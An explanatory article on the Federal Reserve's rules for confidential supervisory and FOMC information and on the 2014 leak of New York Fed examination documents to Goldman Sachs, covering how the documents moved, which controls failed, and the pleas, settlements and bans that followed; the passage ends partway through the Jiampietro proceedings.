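# Leaks of confidential Federal Reserve information through staff and consultants

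## What does the Federal Reserve keep confidential, and who can see it?

The Federal Reserve, or the Fed, is the central bank of the United States. It sets short-term interest rates and supervises banks. Both jobs give its staff information that private firms would pay for, and such information has leaked through the Fed's own people several times. In 2012 the interest-rate committee's private deliberations appeared in a report that the consultancy Medley Global Advisors sold to investors. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave bank-examination documents to a former colleague at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The two leaks involved different kinds of confidential information, covered by different rules. Both are also relevant to the newer problem of what happens to the secrets of companies that develop artificial intelligence once outside inspectors can see them.

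### The Board, the Reserve Banks and the rate-setting committee

The Board of Governors (the Board), a federal agency in Washington with seven members, heads the Fed. It oversees twelve regional Reserve Banks, including the New York Fed, and each has its own president and board of directors. The Board has the power to supervise banks and delegates much of the daily work to the Reserve Banks. An inspector at a bank in Manhattan therefore usually works for the New York Fed but acts on the Board's authority, and the examination papers on that inspector's laptop are legally Board records.

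These inspectors are called examiners. They visit small banks from time to time, but a very large bank has a team that works on it all year, under a leader who serves as the bank's main contact at the Reserve Bank. Examiners read internal reports and loan files, question managers and check whether the bank measures its risks properly. They then write up their findings, tell the bank what to fix and give it a rating, which is shared with the bank but not the public. An examiner on one of the permanent teams can spend years reading a single bank's documents and talking to its staff.

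The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates and decides on the Fed's bond purchases. The seven Board members and five of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents vote, while the other seven presidents join the discussion but don't vote. The committee therefore has 19 participants, 12 of them voters, and meets eight times a year (Sheehan, *Shape of the FOMC in 2026*). Under its rulebook, the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026), the committee's secretary, lawyers and economists may also attend, as may the manager of the Fed's market trading. Each non-voting president may bring an adviser, and the Chair can admit a limited number of other staff.

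### Secrets about one bank

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is what examiners learn about a bank. The Board defines it in 12 CFR part 261, whose current text is in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. CSI is nonpublic information that freedom-of-information law exempts from release because it relates to bank examinations. It includes anything the Board or a Reserve Bank creates or obtains through supervision, investigations or enforcement, and any information "derived from or related to" that material.

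Examination reports and supervisory letters are confidential supervisory information (CSI), and so is a paragraph in a consultant's slide deck that reveals what a report said, whoever holds the deck. Documents that a bank prepares for its own business and keeps in its own files are not CSI, provided they contain none. If the bank gives an examiner a copy of such a document, the Fed's copy is CSI even though the bank's own copy is not.

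All CSI remains the Board's property, even in the hands of the bank it describes. Unless the regulation makes an exception, nobody who holds it may disclose it, or use it for an unauthorised purpose, without prior written permission from the Board's General Counsel, its chief lawyer. Fed staff are under a ban of their own. They may share nonpublic information only with Fed colleagues who are entitled to it for their official duties, so working at the Fed is not enough. (Whether a breach is also a crime depends on other statutes.)

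The exceptions start with the bank and get narrower further out:

- The bank may show its CSI to its own directors, officers and employees, and to those of its affiliates, when business calls for it.
- Its lawyers and auditors may see CSI when their work for the bank requires it.
- Consultants and other contractors may see it if they need it for the job. They must agree in writing to use it for nothing else, and the bank must keep a record of what it disclosed to them.
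- Other bank regulators may get it from the Fed for legitimate supervisory purposes. A bank that wants to show them its own documents containing CSI needs the agreement of its contact at the Reserve Bank.
- Almost anyone else, a party to a lawsuit for example, has to write to the General Counsel and show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality.

An investment bank or consultancy that advises a bank can lawfully hold that client's confidential supervisory information, but must get it from the client under contract, not from a personal contact at the Fed.

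Many people might want a contact with access to a bank's confidential supervisory information. The bank itself would like to know what its examiners think before the formal report arrives. An adviser with that knowledge can give better advice and win clients. A rival could learn where the bank is weak, and a potential buyer could learn whether the regulator has found something that might lower the price or delay approval. Dailey describes how secrecy can hinder mergers under the comparable rules of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks. A bank may need to tell the other party about a regulatory matter, but it must first apply for permission and wait up to 20 working days. Because bank ratings aren't published, a bad one stays informative at least until the next examination.

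In 2026, regulators moved to tighten their own handling of examination data and to let banks share more confidential information. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that in July they said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, use alternatives such as reading it on the bank's premises, and tell banks of any compromise within 72 hours. In August, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed letting banks disclose CSI without prior approval in six situations. Two of these are disclosure to affiliates and to US-based service providers that have signed confidentiality agreements, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). The FDIC has proposed similar changes, which the law firm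 Morrison Foerster describes in *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*.

The Fed is at an earlier stage. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said in January that it was reviewing its own rules to help banks coordinate against fraud and to reduce the scope for abuse by supervisors, ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reported. All of this concerns what banks may pass on. A separate rule bans leaks by the Fed's own staff.

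### Secrets about the whole market

The Federal Reserve defines FOMC information as privileged information that policymakers and staff obtain through their work for the committee, including views expressed at meetings, the reasons for those views, votes and staff forecasts. The definition covers conversations about confidential committee matters as well as documents. This information concerns anyone who owns a bond or owes a mortgage, and it becomes outdated quickly.

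Traders want this information because prices jump when the committee surprises them. On 4 February 1994 the Fed issued its first statement after a meeting, announcing its first rate rise in five years, and the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 2.4% that day (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Someone who knew about the rise a day earlier could have made a great deal of money, but that advantage ended once the Fed made its announcement.

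The committee sorts its confidential information into three classes. The main document in the first two is the Tealbook, a briefing that Board staff write for each meeting. Part A covers the economic outlook, and part B covers the policy options.

| Class | What it covers | Who may see it at most Reserve Banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Policymakers' own input: nonpublic views on future policy, who said what, draft minutes, transcripts, Tealbook B | The president, the first vice president, seven others and a few office support staff |
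| II | Staff forecasts (Tealbook A), reports on the Fed's market operations | The president, the first vice president, eleven others and a few office support staff |
| III | Background material such as meeting agendas and data sheets | No fixed number |

The numerical caps do not apply to the Board, which writes most of this material, or to the New York Fed, which carries out the committee's trades. Everyone with access, wherever they work, must need the information for their job. They must agree to the handling rules and repeat the training every year. Staff who leave the Fed must give up any documents they hold and must not disclose the material for as long as it stays confidential.

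The Fed lowers these classifications over time. Class II material drops to Class III six months after the meeting. Tealbook B drops to Class II after six months and to Class III after a year. Public release follows a separate schedule. The Fed publishes a statement when the meeting ends and the minutes three weeks later. It releases transcripts and most other documents after about five years, though staff may black out passages that are still sensitive. According to Rugaber, Alan Greenspan, the chair from 1987 to 2006, began publishing minutes and transcripts under pressure from Congress. Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, reported in October that Hetzel, a former official of the Richmond Fed, has called for earlier release of the Tealbook and the transcripts to make the Fed more accountable.

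The three-week wait for the minutes matters most for leaks. During that time, the public knows what the committee decided, but not how strong the disagreement was or what would persuade the committee to go further next time. That information would be valuable to a trader betting on the next meeting. Only the committee, or the Chair in writing, can authorise an earlier release.

Anyone in the Fed who learns of a possible breach should report it to the committee's secretariat. The committee's secretary or general counsel must then refer it to the Board's inspector general, the independent office that audits and investigates the Board. The Chair decides the punishment for Board staff, a Reserve Bank president decides it for that bank's staff, and the committee decides it for the policymakers who participate in its meetings.

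### What officials may say to outsiders

Federal Reserve policymakers do not discuss the economy or monetary policy with members of the public during the blackout period around each meeting. The blackout begins on the second Saturday before the meeting and ends at midnight on the day after it. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* page lists eight for 2026, the last from 28 November to 10 December. Each lasts 13 days, for a total of 104 days in the year.

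The quiet period protects the committee's decision much better than its discussion. It ends a day after the meeting, but the minutes stay secret for almost three more weeks. During those weeks, officials may talk to outsiders again while they still remember the committee's arguments clearly.

In June 2011, over a year before the Medley report, the committee adopted two policies on what may be said to outsiders. It reaffirmed them in January 2026, though the wording may have changed in between. Policymakers may explain their own views in public, but they may not disclose confidential information, predict what the committee will do or characterise what others said at a meeting beyond what the minutes contain. With anyone who could profit from knowing their personal views on policy, they are to keep to views they have already expressed in public. They also may not hold a private meeting with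 selected clients of a profit-making firm to discuss monetary policy.

The Federal Reserve's (2011) companion policy for staff sets stricter limits. Staff may not give members of the public any personal opinions about future policy decisions or pass on a policymaker's unpublished views. They also may not disclose any information about the economy, or about the Fed's methods for assessing it, that is not widely available and could help someone make money.

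Many of these rules are less strict than they first appear. Policymakers should avoid sharing unpublished views "to the fullest extent possible" and "strive" not to give one firm a prestige advantage over its competitors. A press officer or other Fed employee should sit in on private meetings "whenever practical". The outright ban covers meetings with a firm's selected clients, but neither policy has an equally strict rule against a conversation with the firm's own analyst. Such a conversation must still follow the general principles, but if nobody else is present, only the two participants know whether it did.

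### Why officials talk to policy intelligence firms

Policy intelligence firms work in that gap. They sell investors, such as hedge funds and asset managers, informed guesses about what governments and central banks will do next, through written reports and conversations with analysts. The analysts rely mostly on public material, reading every speech and set of minutes, and know from long experience how particular policymakers think. They also talk to officials. The trade is legitimate but awkward, because the product becomes more valuable the closer it gets to what the committee is keeping secret.

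The Fed gives several general reasons for outside contacts. Policymakers and staff need to hear from people in business and markets to understand current conditions. Staff improve their forecasting methods by discussing them with academics and other outside analysts. Explaining decisions helps households and businesses plan and, in the committee's view, makes policy more effective. Open discussion makes officials more accountable. Don Kohn, a former vice chair, argued in American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* that markets, the public and legislators need to understand why the Fed acts as it does and how it might react to new data.

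The first argument against private contacts with these firms is that it is unfair for a public institution's thinking to reach paying subscribers first. Even an official who reveals nothing gives the firm some prestige, since it can tell customers that it has access. The Fed acknowledges this in its own rule about prestige advantages. An analyst who speaks to several officials can also infer more than any of them meant to disclose, and it is hard to establish afterwards who disclosed what.

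The objections to private meetings look stronger than the reasons for them where those reasons, like Kohn's remark, are about explaining policy and being accountable for it, because these are arguments for speaking in public. Only gathering information really calls for a private meeting, and for that the official mostly has to listen. In the committee's own example of an acceptable private meeting, officials collect information about the economy and reveal no view of policy that they have not already made public.

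The Fed is changing how much it tells the public. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, has sharply shortened the post-meeting statement and dropped its guidance about future rate moves. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), Warsh argues that markets work better when investors study the economy instead of guessing how the Fed will react. If investors make that shift, inside knowledge of the committee may become less appealing, but it could just as easily become more valuable because the public statement contains less. A task force on communications is reviewing how the Fed conveys its deliberations and decisions, and Warsh expects its findings by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) page lists the task force's leaders as Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King.

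## How did New York Fed documents reach Goldman Sachs in 2014?

The documents leaked to Goldman Sachs contained confidential information about individual banks and how the Fed examines them. From July to September 2014, Jason Gross, an examiner at the New York Fed, sent them to Rohit Bansal, a friend and former supervisor who had moved to Goldman. Bansal shared some of them with colleagues, including his boss, Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who advised banks on mergers and regulation. Goldman found out on 26 September, when a senior banker opened an attachment from Bansal and asked where it had come from.

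Most of the evidence comes from legal proceedings, and some of it is much firmer than the rest:

- Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty in November 2015 to misdemeanour theft of confidential information, the Federal Reserve Board (2015) announced. Their admissions in court are firm evidence but give little detail.
- Goldman settled with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), the state's bank regulator, in October 2015. According to Investment Executive, it had to admit that an employee had stolen confidential supervisory information (CSI), that managers had failed to supervise that employee effectively and that its policies were inadequate. The rest of the NYDFS account is the department's own finding.
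- Goldman settled with the Board in August 2016. No judge ruled on the facts in the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist*. The Board brought charges against Jiampietro on the same day, and those charges are allegations.
- The most detailed source is the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition*, which the administrative law judge Jennifer Whang signed on 7 December 2021. Whang had to decide which charges against Jiampietro she could resolve without a hearing, so she separated the facts that both sides accepted from those they disputed. She gave no weight to Bansal's testimony. Jiampietro and the Board settled in 2022, as RegReport's *Fed bars former Goldman Sachs employee over disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2022) reported, and Whang's findings never became a final decision by the Board.

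### Bansal, Gross and Jiampietro

Bansal was an examiner at the New York Fed from 2007 to March 2014, according to Courthouse News. By the time he left, he was the central point of contact for a mid-sized New York bank, called Bank A in the proceedings, and had led examinations of it.

Bansal left the New York Fed on bad terms. According to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*, NYDFS found that he had taken his work BlackBerry overseas without permission and falsified records to show that he had permission, and that the Fed had forced him to resign. In Jiampietro's case, the two sides disagreed about whether Bansal had resigned or the Fed had dismissed him for poor performance. Whang did not resolve that question, but saw credible evidence that Bansal had a history of misconduct and dishonesty. By all accounts, neither Goldman nor Jiampietro knew about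 that history when Goldman hired Bansal.

Gross stayed at the New York Fed. Business Standard reported that Bansal had worked with him as a supervisory manager, and prosecutors described the two as friends.

Jiampietro had also worked for a regulator, as a senior adviser to the chair of the FDIC, before joining Goldman's Financial Institutions Group in February 2011. He built a practice there advising mid-sized banks on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession, and on how regulation might affect their mergers. He was the lead banker for several clients, including Bank A, one of the most important.

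In his review for 2013, his managers told him to concentrate on more lucrative work, such as mergers. They also warned him to protect the sensitive information he handled and "be careful not to email around regulatory orders or similar feedback". Neither side in the case disputed this advice. The Board alleged that his ratings that year were in the bottom 10% of Goldman's managing directors, which would have given him a reason to want new business quickly.

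### Goldman already had confidential material

Goldman was using confidential supervisory information (CSI) well before Bansal arrived. In 2014 the rules did not yet have an exception for consultants, so a bank needed the regulator's permission to show CSI to an investment bank.

In May 2012 Jiampietro signed a client engagement letter acknowledging that Goldman could not receive CSI without regulatory permission. Yet Whang recorded numerous earlier occasions when he received and used CSI from client banks with no sign that they had permission to share it. Jiampietro did not dispute this, and testified, "I was getting all sorts of information that I now know was CSI."

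He argued that nobody had trained him to recognise CSI and that everyone in the group did the same. His lawyers listed several dozen Goldman employees who, they said, had corresponded about such material. Whang did not rule on how common the practice was, but the Board's case against Goldman supports part of his defence. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) found that Goldman had lacked adequate policies, procedures and training on CSI since at least 2012. According to its order, Goldman also failed to monitor email for documents containing CSI.

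Before Bansal, Goldman's information came from clients, who could share only what regulators had told them about themselves. Bansal had sources at the Fed. Gross could supply the Fed's internal working papers, and Bansal's other Fed contacts may have known a bank's rating before the bank did. Because the group often received regulatory papers from clients, another document about a client's examination would not necessarily have looked stolen, which may also help explain why the new material drew so little attention at first.

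### The interviews and the ethics notice

Bansal applied to Goldman in April 2014. He and Jiampietro got on well and talked often during the hiring process, and Bansal later thanked him for his support and guidance.

The Board alleged that Jiampietro met Bansal at least three times, coached him for interviews with others at Goldman, and used these contacts to ask for information about "regulatory and supervisory issues". This allegation is weaker than it may sound, because an adviser to banks could properly ask a former examiner many questions about regulation, and the Board did not specify any confidential document that Jiampietro requested during the interviews. It did allege such requests in connection with Bansal's work at Goldman. Jiampietro denied ever asking Bansal to obtain CSI, and Whang left the matter for a hearing because it depended on which of the two men was telling the truth.

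Both sides accepted that Jiampietro knew what Bansal had worked on. Bansal had led an examination of Bank A using a draft Fed framework that was not public, while Jiampietro was advising the same bank on a possible merger. It would have been hard to use Bansal's expertise on Bank A without getting close to information he had to keep confidential.

In May 2014, the New York Fed's ethics office gave Bansal a notice, which he signed, barring him from "knowingly accepting compensation as an employee, officer, director, or consultant" from Bank A until 1 February 2015, according to WealthBriefing. NYDFS found that Bansal gave the notice to Goldman. Inquirer Business' *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case* reported that Goldman assigned him to work on Bank A anyway.

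Goldman's outside lawyers interpreted the notice as a ban only on direct dealings with the client, which left Bansal free to work on Bank A's affairs inside Goldman. Jiampietro's side gave this account, and the Board's lawyers did not dispute it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Rising Scrutiny as Banks Hire from the Fed*, a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the leak, said the Fed's guidance was apparently somewhat ambiguous. Bansal had assured colleagues that he could help behind the scenes if he had no contact with the bank's employees.

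NYDFS took a stricter view and treated the assignment as a violation. American Banker described the notice as a ban on any work related to the bank, but the quoted wording is narrower and concerns pay from the bank. Bansal's salary came from Goldman, which was advising the bank. The lawyers' interpretation was therefore possible, but it defeated the purpose of the rule because it let Bansal do almost anything for Bank A except talk to it.

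Several Bank A executives had a poor opinion of Bansal, their former examiner, which was another reason to keep him out of sight. According to the Board's lawyers, Jiampietro assured the executives that Bansal would not be on the team covering the bank. Bansal started on 21 July 2014, with about six months of the restriction left, and that day Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

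### How the documents travelled

Bansal obtained about 35 documents from Gross on about 20 occasions, according to NYDFS. Gross emailed them to Bansal's personal address, and Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account. American Banker reported that he then circulated some to senior staff, including Jiampietro and a partner. Bansal had been at Goldman for less than ten weeks when the leak came to light, so Gross was sending him documents about twice a week.

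Prosecutors said Gross took the information at Bansal's direction, according to NDTV. Newsday reported that they dated the transfers from July to September and said the information concerned at least one bank. In court, Gross admitted giving Bansal information in August, according to Benefits Canada's *Federal Reserve info leaker pleads guilty*. His plea confirms the leak, but the count of 35 documents comes from the NYDFS findings.

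Whang's order and the Board's charges describe the most important items:

- parts of a draft Fed framework for examining enterprise-wide risk management, meaning how a bank keeps track of all its risks together
- an internal survey, which examiners had completed in autumn 2013, on how banks manage the risk that their financial models are wrong
- the results of a Fed survey on stress testing
- examination reports, assessments and other regulatory papers about Bank A
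- an analysis of asset ratios at a bank that was not a Goldman client.

Bansal gave Jiampietro printed copies of the Bank A documents, which Jiampietro kept in what he called "a pretty large pile" on his desk. Bank A's new rating, the most sensitive fact, reached Goldman without any known document.

### Fed papers in client presentations

Jiampietro's group wanted to sell more regulatory advice. The Board alleged that the group's staff started pitching help with enterprise-wide risk management, model risk and stress tests in July 2014, and that Bansal began drafting parts of the presentations in his first week. It also alleged that Jiampietro asked Bansal to get the Fed's draft framework for use in these pitches, and that a former colleague at the New York Fed supplied it on 24 July, Bansal's fourth day.

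Jiampietro testified that he was interested in the framework because he knew of no published rule on the subject. The framework would also have been useful to the clients. Poor risk management could hold up a merger, and the draft showed what examiners would ask for and how they would judge the answers.

On 18 August Bansal emailed parts of the framework to Jiampietro. He called it "highly confidential", said the Fed had not issued it and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it. Jiampietro agreed and said he would review it on a flight to Washington the next day.

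Jiampietro later said he never opened the attachments, which were marked "Restricted-FR" or "Internal-FR" on each page. Whang found that the email alone was enough to put him on notice. He knew that a subordinate had brought confidential papers from a previous employer, but he did not ask how Bansal had got them or report the matter. Whang found that this breached his duty of care to Goldman. She did not find that he had used the framework himself, because the two sides disagreed about whether he had told Bansal to put it into presentations.

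The next day Bansal sent Jiampietro the model-risk survey, and within three minutes Jiampietro told him to use it "as a guide" for a presentation to another bank, Bank B. Jiampietro said he had read only the subject line before answering. Whang thought this might be true because the reply was so quick and a colleague had complained in Jiampietro's 2013 review that he rarely looked at work in a timely manner. Bansal also sent the stress-testing survey that day, but there is no sign that any of it reached a client.

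Goldman gave the Bank B presentation on 21 August. Its slides included passages copied or paraphrased from the draft framework and the model-risk survey. Jiampietro had approved a draft containing this material, but Whang said the Board still had to show that he had recognised it in its rewritten form, or should have.

The Board's lawyers said the same material appeared in at least four other client presentations that Jiampietro oversaw. Jiampietro pointed out that one took place on 12 August, before Bansal sent him the emails at issue. The date helps Jiampietro more than Goldman, because it suggests Fed material was already in the firm's presentations about three weeks after Bansal arrived.

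There is less evidence that anyone used the printed papers. The Board alleged that Jiampietro requested them in August while Goldman was helping Bank A prepare a presentation to regulators about an acquisition, and that Bank A then hired Goldman for further regulatory work. Jiampietro said that Bansal had offered him some documents to read, and that he had told Bansal to leave them on the desk and never looked at them. He agreed that he would have been alarmed if he had glanced at an examination report. The Board's lawyers did not argue before Whang that he had used or disclosed these papers, and she declined to treat possession alone as misconduct.

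Gabriel Gorenstein, the magistrate judge who sentenced Bansal, called the documents "innocuous" overall but described Bansal's motive as selfish, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*. "Innocuous" seems fair for some of the Bank A papers, since the bank would already have had its own examination reports. It is less convincing for the draft framework, because Goldman's competitors had no lawful way to get it and Goldman used it to seek business. Whang also accepted an expert's argument that leaks can make bank managers less candid with examiners, a harm that can occur even when the leaked document is innocuous.

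### Bank A's rating

Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, which scores its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Bank A was considering a deal that would take its assets over $50 billion, the threshold for counting as systemically important. Its existing management score could complicate approval of the deal. Bank A and Jiampietro agreed to wait for the results of the bank's latest examination, which regulators were due to deliver at a meeting on 24 September.

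Bansal told Jiampietro that the bank's only chance of improving the score was to see the regulators before that meeting and show them what it had fixed. Jiampietro passed this advice on to Bank A's chief financial officer, who didn't take it.

On the evening of 23 September, after dinner with some former New York Fed colleagues, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that it "looks like no upgrade" to the management score. They spoke by phone from 10:40 to 10:50 pm, and Jiampietro confirmed that Bansal meant Bank A's CAMELS rating. He later testified that he did not know, ask or care where Bansal had got the information. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called the chief financial officer, and they talked for 61 minutes.

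The next day, before his planned meeting with Bank A's chief executive, Jiampietro gave the rating to colleagues at Goldman, including his supervisor, Scott Romanoff. He admitted this but denied telling the chief financial officer the night before. Whang found that denial "simply not credible" given the timing, and concluded that he had disclosed CSI without permission. The Board also alleged that he had asked Bansal to find out the rating in advance, but this remained in dispute.

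Goldman gained less than a day's notice, since Bank A was about to hear the result from its regulators. Goldman could use that time to prepare advice for the chief executive. If Bansal heard the rating in conversation at dinner, no filter on the Fed's email would have caught it.

Jiampietro argued that his colleagues already knew the rating from the client and the FDIC, and believed those sources were lawful. Whang found no evidence that they knew the new result. Still, bankers used to hearing ratings from clients might not have thought to ask about the source.

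### The attachment that exposed the leak

On the morning of Friday 26 September, Bansal joined a conference call with Jiampietro and two more senior Goldman executives. During the call he circulated a spreadsheet containing the asset-ratio analysis by email. Romanoff opened it, saw that the bank was not a Goldman client and asked where the document came from. According to Jiampietro, Bansal answered that it was company-specific information from his time at the Fed. Romanoff alerted Goldman's legal and compliance departments.

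Bansal's answer may have been incomplete. *Goldman Fires Bankers After Getting Confidential Fed Info* (ThinkAdvisor, 2014) cites a person briefed on the matter who said Bansal had forwarded an email from Gross.

The bank's identity seems to have mattered because the bank wasn't a client, so Romanoff could not assume that the analysis had come from one. Five weeks earlier, Jiampietro had received an email openly labelled as confidential Fed material and had told nobody.

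Goldman's general counsel told the New York Fed's top lawyer the same day, and the firm notified other regulators within days, according to an internal memo that ThinkAdvisor described. When Goldman's investigators interviewed Jiampietro, he told them about the printed documents in his office. On 3 October Goldman dismissed both men. It said it dismissed Jiampietro because he had failed to report having confidential information that he should not have had.

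The New York Fed (2014) said it alerted law enforcement as soon as it learned of Goldman's suspicions. It dismissed Gross in October and referred the matter to federal prosecutors in Manhattan. The public heard of the dismissals in November, and several accounts give the impression that they also happened then. The New York Times published its report on 19 November, two days before a Senate hearing on whether the New York Fed was too close to the banks it supervised.

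Bank A may have been among the last to learn of the leak. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted that the Times withheld the bank's name because the bank was unaware of the leak when the Times prepared its report. That was more than seven weeks after Goldman had told the Fed. Regulators have since promised to notify affected banks within 72 hours.

### The controls that failed

Goldman and the New York Fed both had plenty of rules, but most relied on the people they restrained to follow them. They would fail if an examiner chose to break them or a manager chose not to ask questions. The main exception was the New York Fed's technology to detect and prevent the forwarding of confidential information. The New York Fed listed this technology in its November 2014 statement, but did not say whether it was running that summer or had raised any alert about Gross.

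| Control | What happened | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Fed staff agreed to protect CSI, received training and certified each year that they would follow the code of conduct | Gross gave Bansal confidential information | Gross's guilty plea |
| The New York Fed used technology against improper forwarding | Gross emailed documents to a personal address, on about 20 occasions | NYDFS finding; unclear whether the technology was in use |
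| At departure, the New York Fed told staff to take no confidential information | Bansal got documents from a friend who still worked there | Both guilty pleas |
| The New York Fed barred former staff from substantive business contact with it on matters they had handled | Bansal obtained documents about Bank A from Gross | NYDFS finding; whether this counted as "business contact" is untested |
| The ethics office barred Bansal from taking pay from Bank A until February 2015 | Goldman received the notice and assigned him to internal work on Bank A | NYDFS finding; his work on Bank A was undisputed before Whang |
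| Goldman interviewed Bansal before hiring him | It did not learn of his misconduct at the Fed | Whang's reading of the evidence |
| Goldman's engagement letters ruled out receiving CSI without permission | Jiampietro signed one and received CSI from clients | Undisputed before Whang |
| Goldman banned the use of material from previous employers | Fed material appeared in the Bank B presentation | The Board described the policy in its charges; the use was undisputed |
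| Jiampietro's managers warned him in 2013 to protect sensitive information | He gave Bank A's unpublished rating to colleagues | Jiampietro's admission |
| Bansal's email of 18 August said that the framework was highly confidential | Jiampietro promised not to distribute it and did not report it | Whang's finding |
| Jiampietro reviewed the Bank B slides | He approved a draft containing Fed material | Apparently undisputed; whether he recognised the material was not settled |

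## Who was punished for the Goldman leak, and what was proved?

Gross, Bansal, Jiampietro and Goldman were all punished for the leak, in cases that ran from October 2015 to April 2022. Every case ended in a guilty plea or a settlement, so the full account of the leak was never tested at trial.

| Who | Date | Legal basis | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman | 28 October 2015 | Settlement with NYDFS under New York banking law | $50 million; no new consulting work of certain kinds for three years |
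| Gross | Plea 4 November 2015, sentence 16 March 2016 | Misdemeanour theft of government property | One year's probation, 200 hours' community service, $2,000 fine; ban from banking |
| Bansal | Plea 5 November 2015, sentence 2016 | Misdemeanour theft of government property | Two years' probation, 300 hours' community service, $5,000 fine |
| Bansal | 5 November 2015 | Agreed order with the Board | Permanent ban from banking |
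| Bansal | 2016 | Settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Bar from working with brokers, investment advisers and municipal securities dealers |
| Goldman | 2 August 2016 | Agreed order with the Board under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act | $36.3 million; new controls |
| Jiampietro | 1 April 2022 | Agreed prohibition order under the same act | Permanent ban from banking, with no admission |

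### The two guilty pleas

The charge against Bansal carried at most a year in prison, International Business Times reported. Prosecutors might find the same charge harder to bring today. In this case, prosecutors sought prison for both men and asked for six to twelve months for Gross, according to the blogger pedrogrima (2016), repeating a Reuters report. Magistrate Judge Gorenstein instead gave Gross probation and community service, as Kass (2016) also reported in *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman*.

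Bansal's sentence was somewhat heavier, which fits the prosecutors' view that he had directed Gross. AP's *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case* reports the judge's reasoning that the loss of a banking career and the shame of exposure on the internet would deter others.

The bans probably hurt Bansal and Gross more than the fines did. On the day of his plea, Bansal agreed to a permanent ban and promised to cooperate with the Board's continuing investigation, which led to the charges against Jiampietro nine months later. The SEC's bar, reported in BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*, also closed off much of the securities industry. Gross's plea agreement banned him from insured banks. Greene, a New York Fed lawyer, told him in a letter, *Criminal Conviction* (2016), that a ban was automatic anyway because his crime involved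 dishonesty or breach of trust.

### What Goldman paid and accepted

Goldman admitted to NYDFS that it had failed to supervise Bansal and lacked adequate policies on post-employment restrictions for former government employees, according to Hamblin (2015), in *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million*. For three years, Goldman could not accept new consulting work that required NYDFS to authorise the disclosure of confidential information, Courthouse News reported. It could still finish existing engagements and give regulatory advice to banks whose confidential information belonged to other regulators.

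The Federal Reserve Board's $36.3 million penalty went to the US Treasury. The Board's order also required Goldman to monitor staff email for misuse of confidential supervisory information (CSI), train the relevant staff every year and block employees' access to any CSI it held without permission. In return, the Board promised to take no further action against the firm over conduct the Board already knew about. The Board lifted the order in 2021, Compliance Week reported that November.

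The order also barred Goldman from rehiring people involved in the leak, but only if they had been formally disciplined at Goldman and had already left. It did not cover participants who kept their jobs.

### What the Board had to prove against Jiampietro

In August 2016 the Board accused Jiampietro of asking Bansal to obtain the Fed's papers and using them to win business. It sought a permanent ban and a fine of $337,500, equal to nine days at the maximum daily rate of $37,500. Ingram (2016) reported in *Fed penalizes Goldman Sachs for use of confidential data* that Jiampietro's lawyer, Adam Ford, called the allegations demonstrably false.

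To ban someone from banking, the Board must prove three things:

- Misconduct, which can mean breaking a law or regulation, engaging in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, or breaching a fiduciary duty (the duty to act carefully and loyally for an employer).
- An effect, such as a loss to the institution or a gain to the person.
- Culpability, meaning personal dishonesty, or wilful or continuing disregard for the institution's safety and soundness.

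The Board has to show that each element is more likely than not to be true. This is the ordinary civil standard, which Whang restated in the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Respondent's Motion in Limine* (2022). The fine required misconduct and either a pattern of misconduct, a personal gain or more than a minimal loss to the firm. The Board could therefore fine a careless manager without proving dishonesty, but carelessness alone would not support a ban.

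### Why the case started again

The first administrative law judge, Christopher McNeil, never heard live witnesses. The fullest account of this stage is one-sided because it comes from Jiampietro's lawsuit against the Board, *Complaint in the Nature of Mandamus to the Board of Governors* (Jiampietro, 2018).

Bansal was the main source for the claim that Jiampietro had ordered the theft. When Jiampietro's lawyers questioned Bansal under oath in December 2016, he insisted he had resigned from the New York Fed, which they said was false. He also said as many as five other Goldman employees had heard Jiampietro tell him to take documents and had also told him to take them. According to the lawsuit, all four witnesses the Board's lawyers had examined said Jiampietro did not know about the theft. The Board's lawyers then asked McNeil to decide the case without Bansal's testimony, using emails and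 Jiampietro's admissions.

On 5 June 2017 McNeil ruled for the Board. Jiampietro said the ruling covered all three counts; Whang later said it granted the Board's motion in part. In July McNeil ordered a further hearing at which, Jiampietro said, he could argue only about the size of the fine. Jiampietro asked the Board to intervene and got no answer. The two sides eventually agreed to forgo the hearing, and on 30 November McNeil recommended the ban and the full fine.

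Under its own rules, the Board had 90 days to decide after the last submissions, which arrived on 29 January 2018. It missed that deadline, and on 30 May Jiampietro asked a federal court in Manhattan to make it either dismiss the case or issue a decision he could appeal. He had good reason to complain, because the public recommendation to ban him was already having some of the effects of a ban, and no appeal court could review it until the Board acted.

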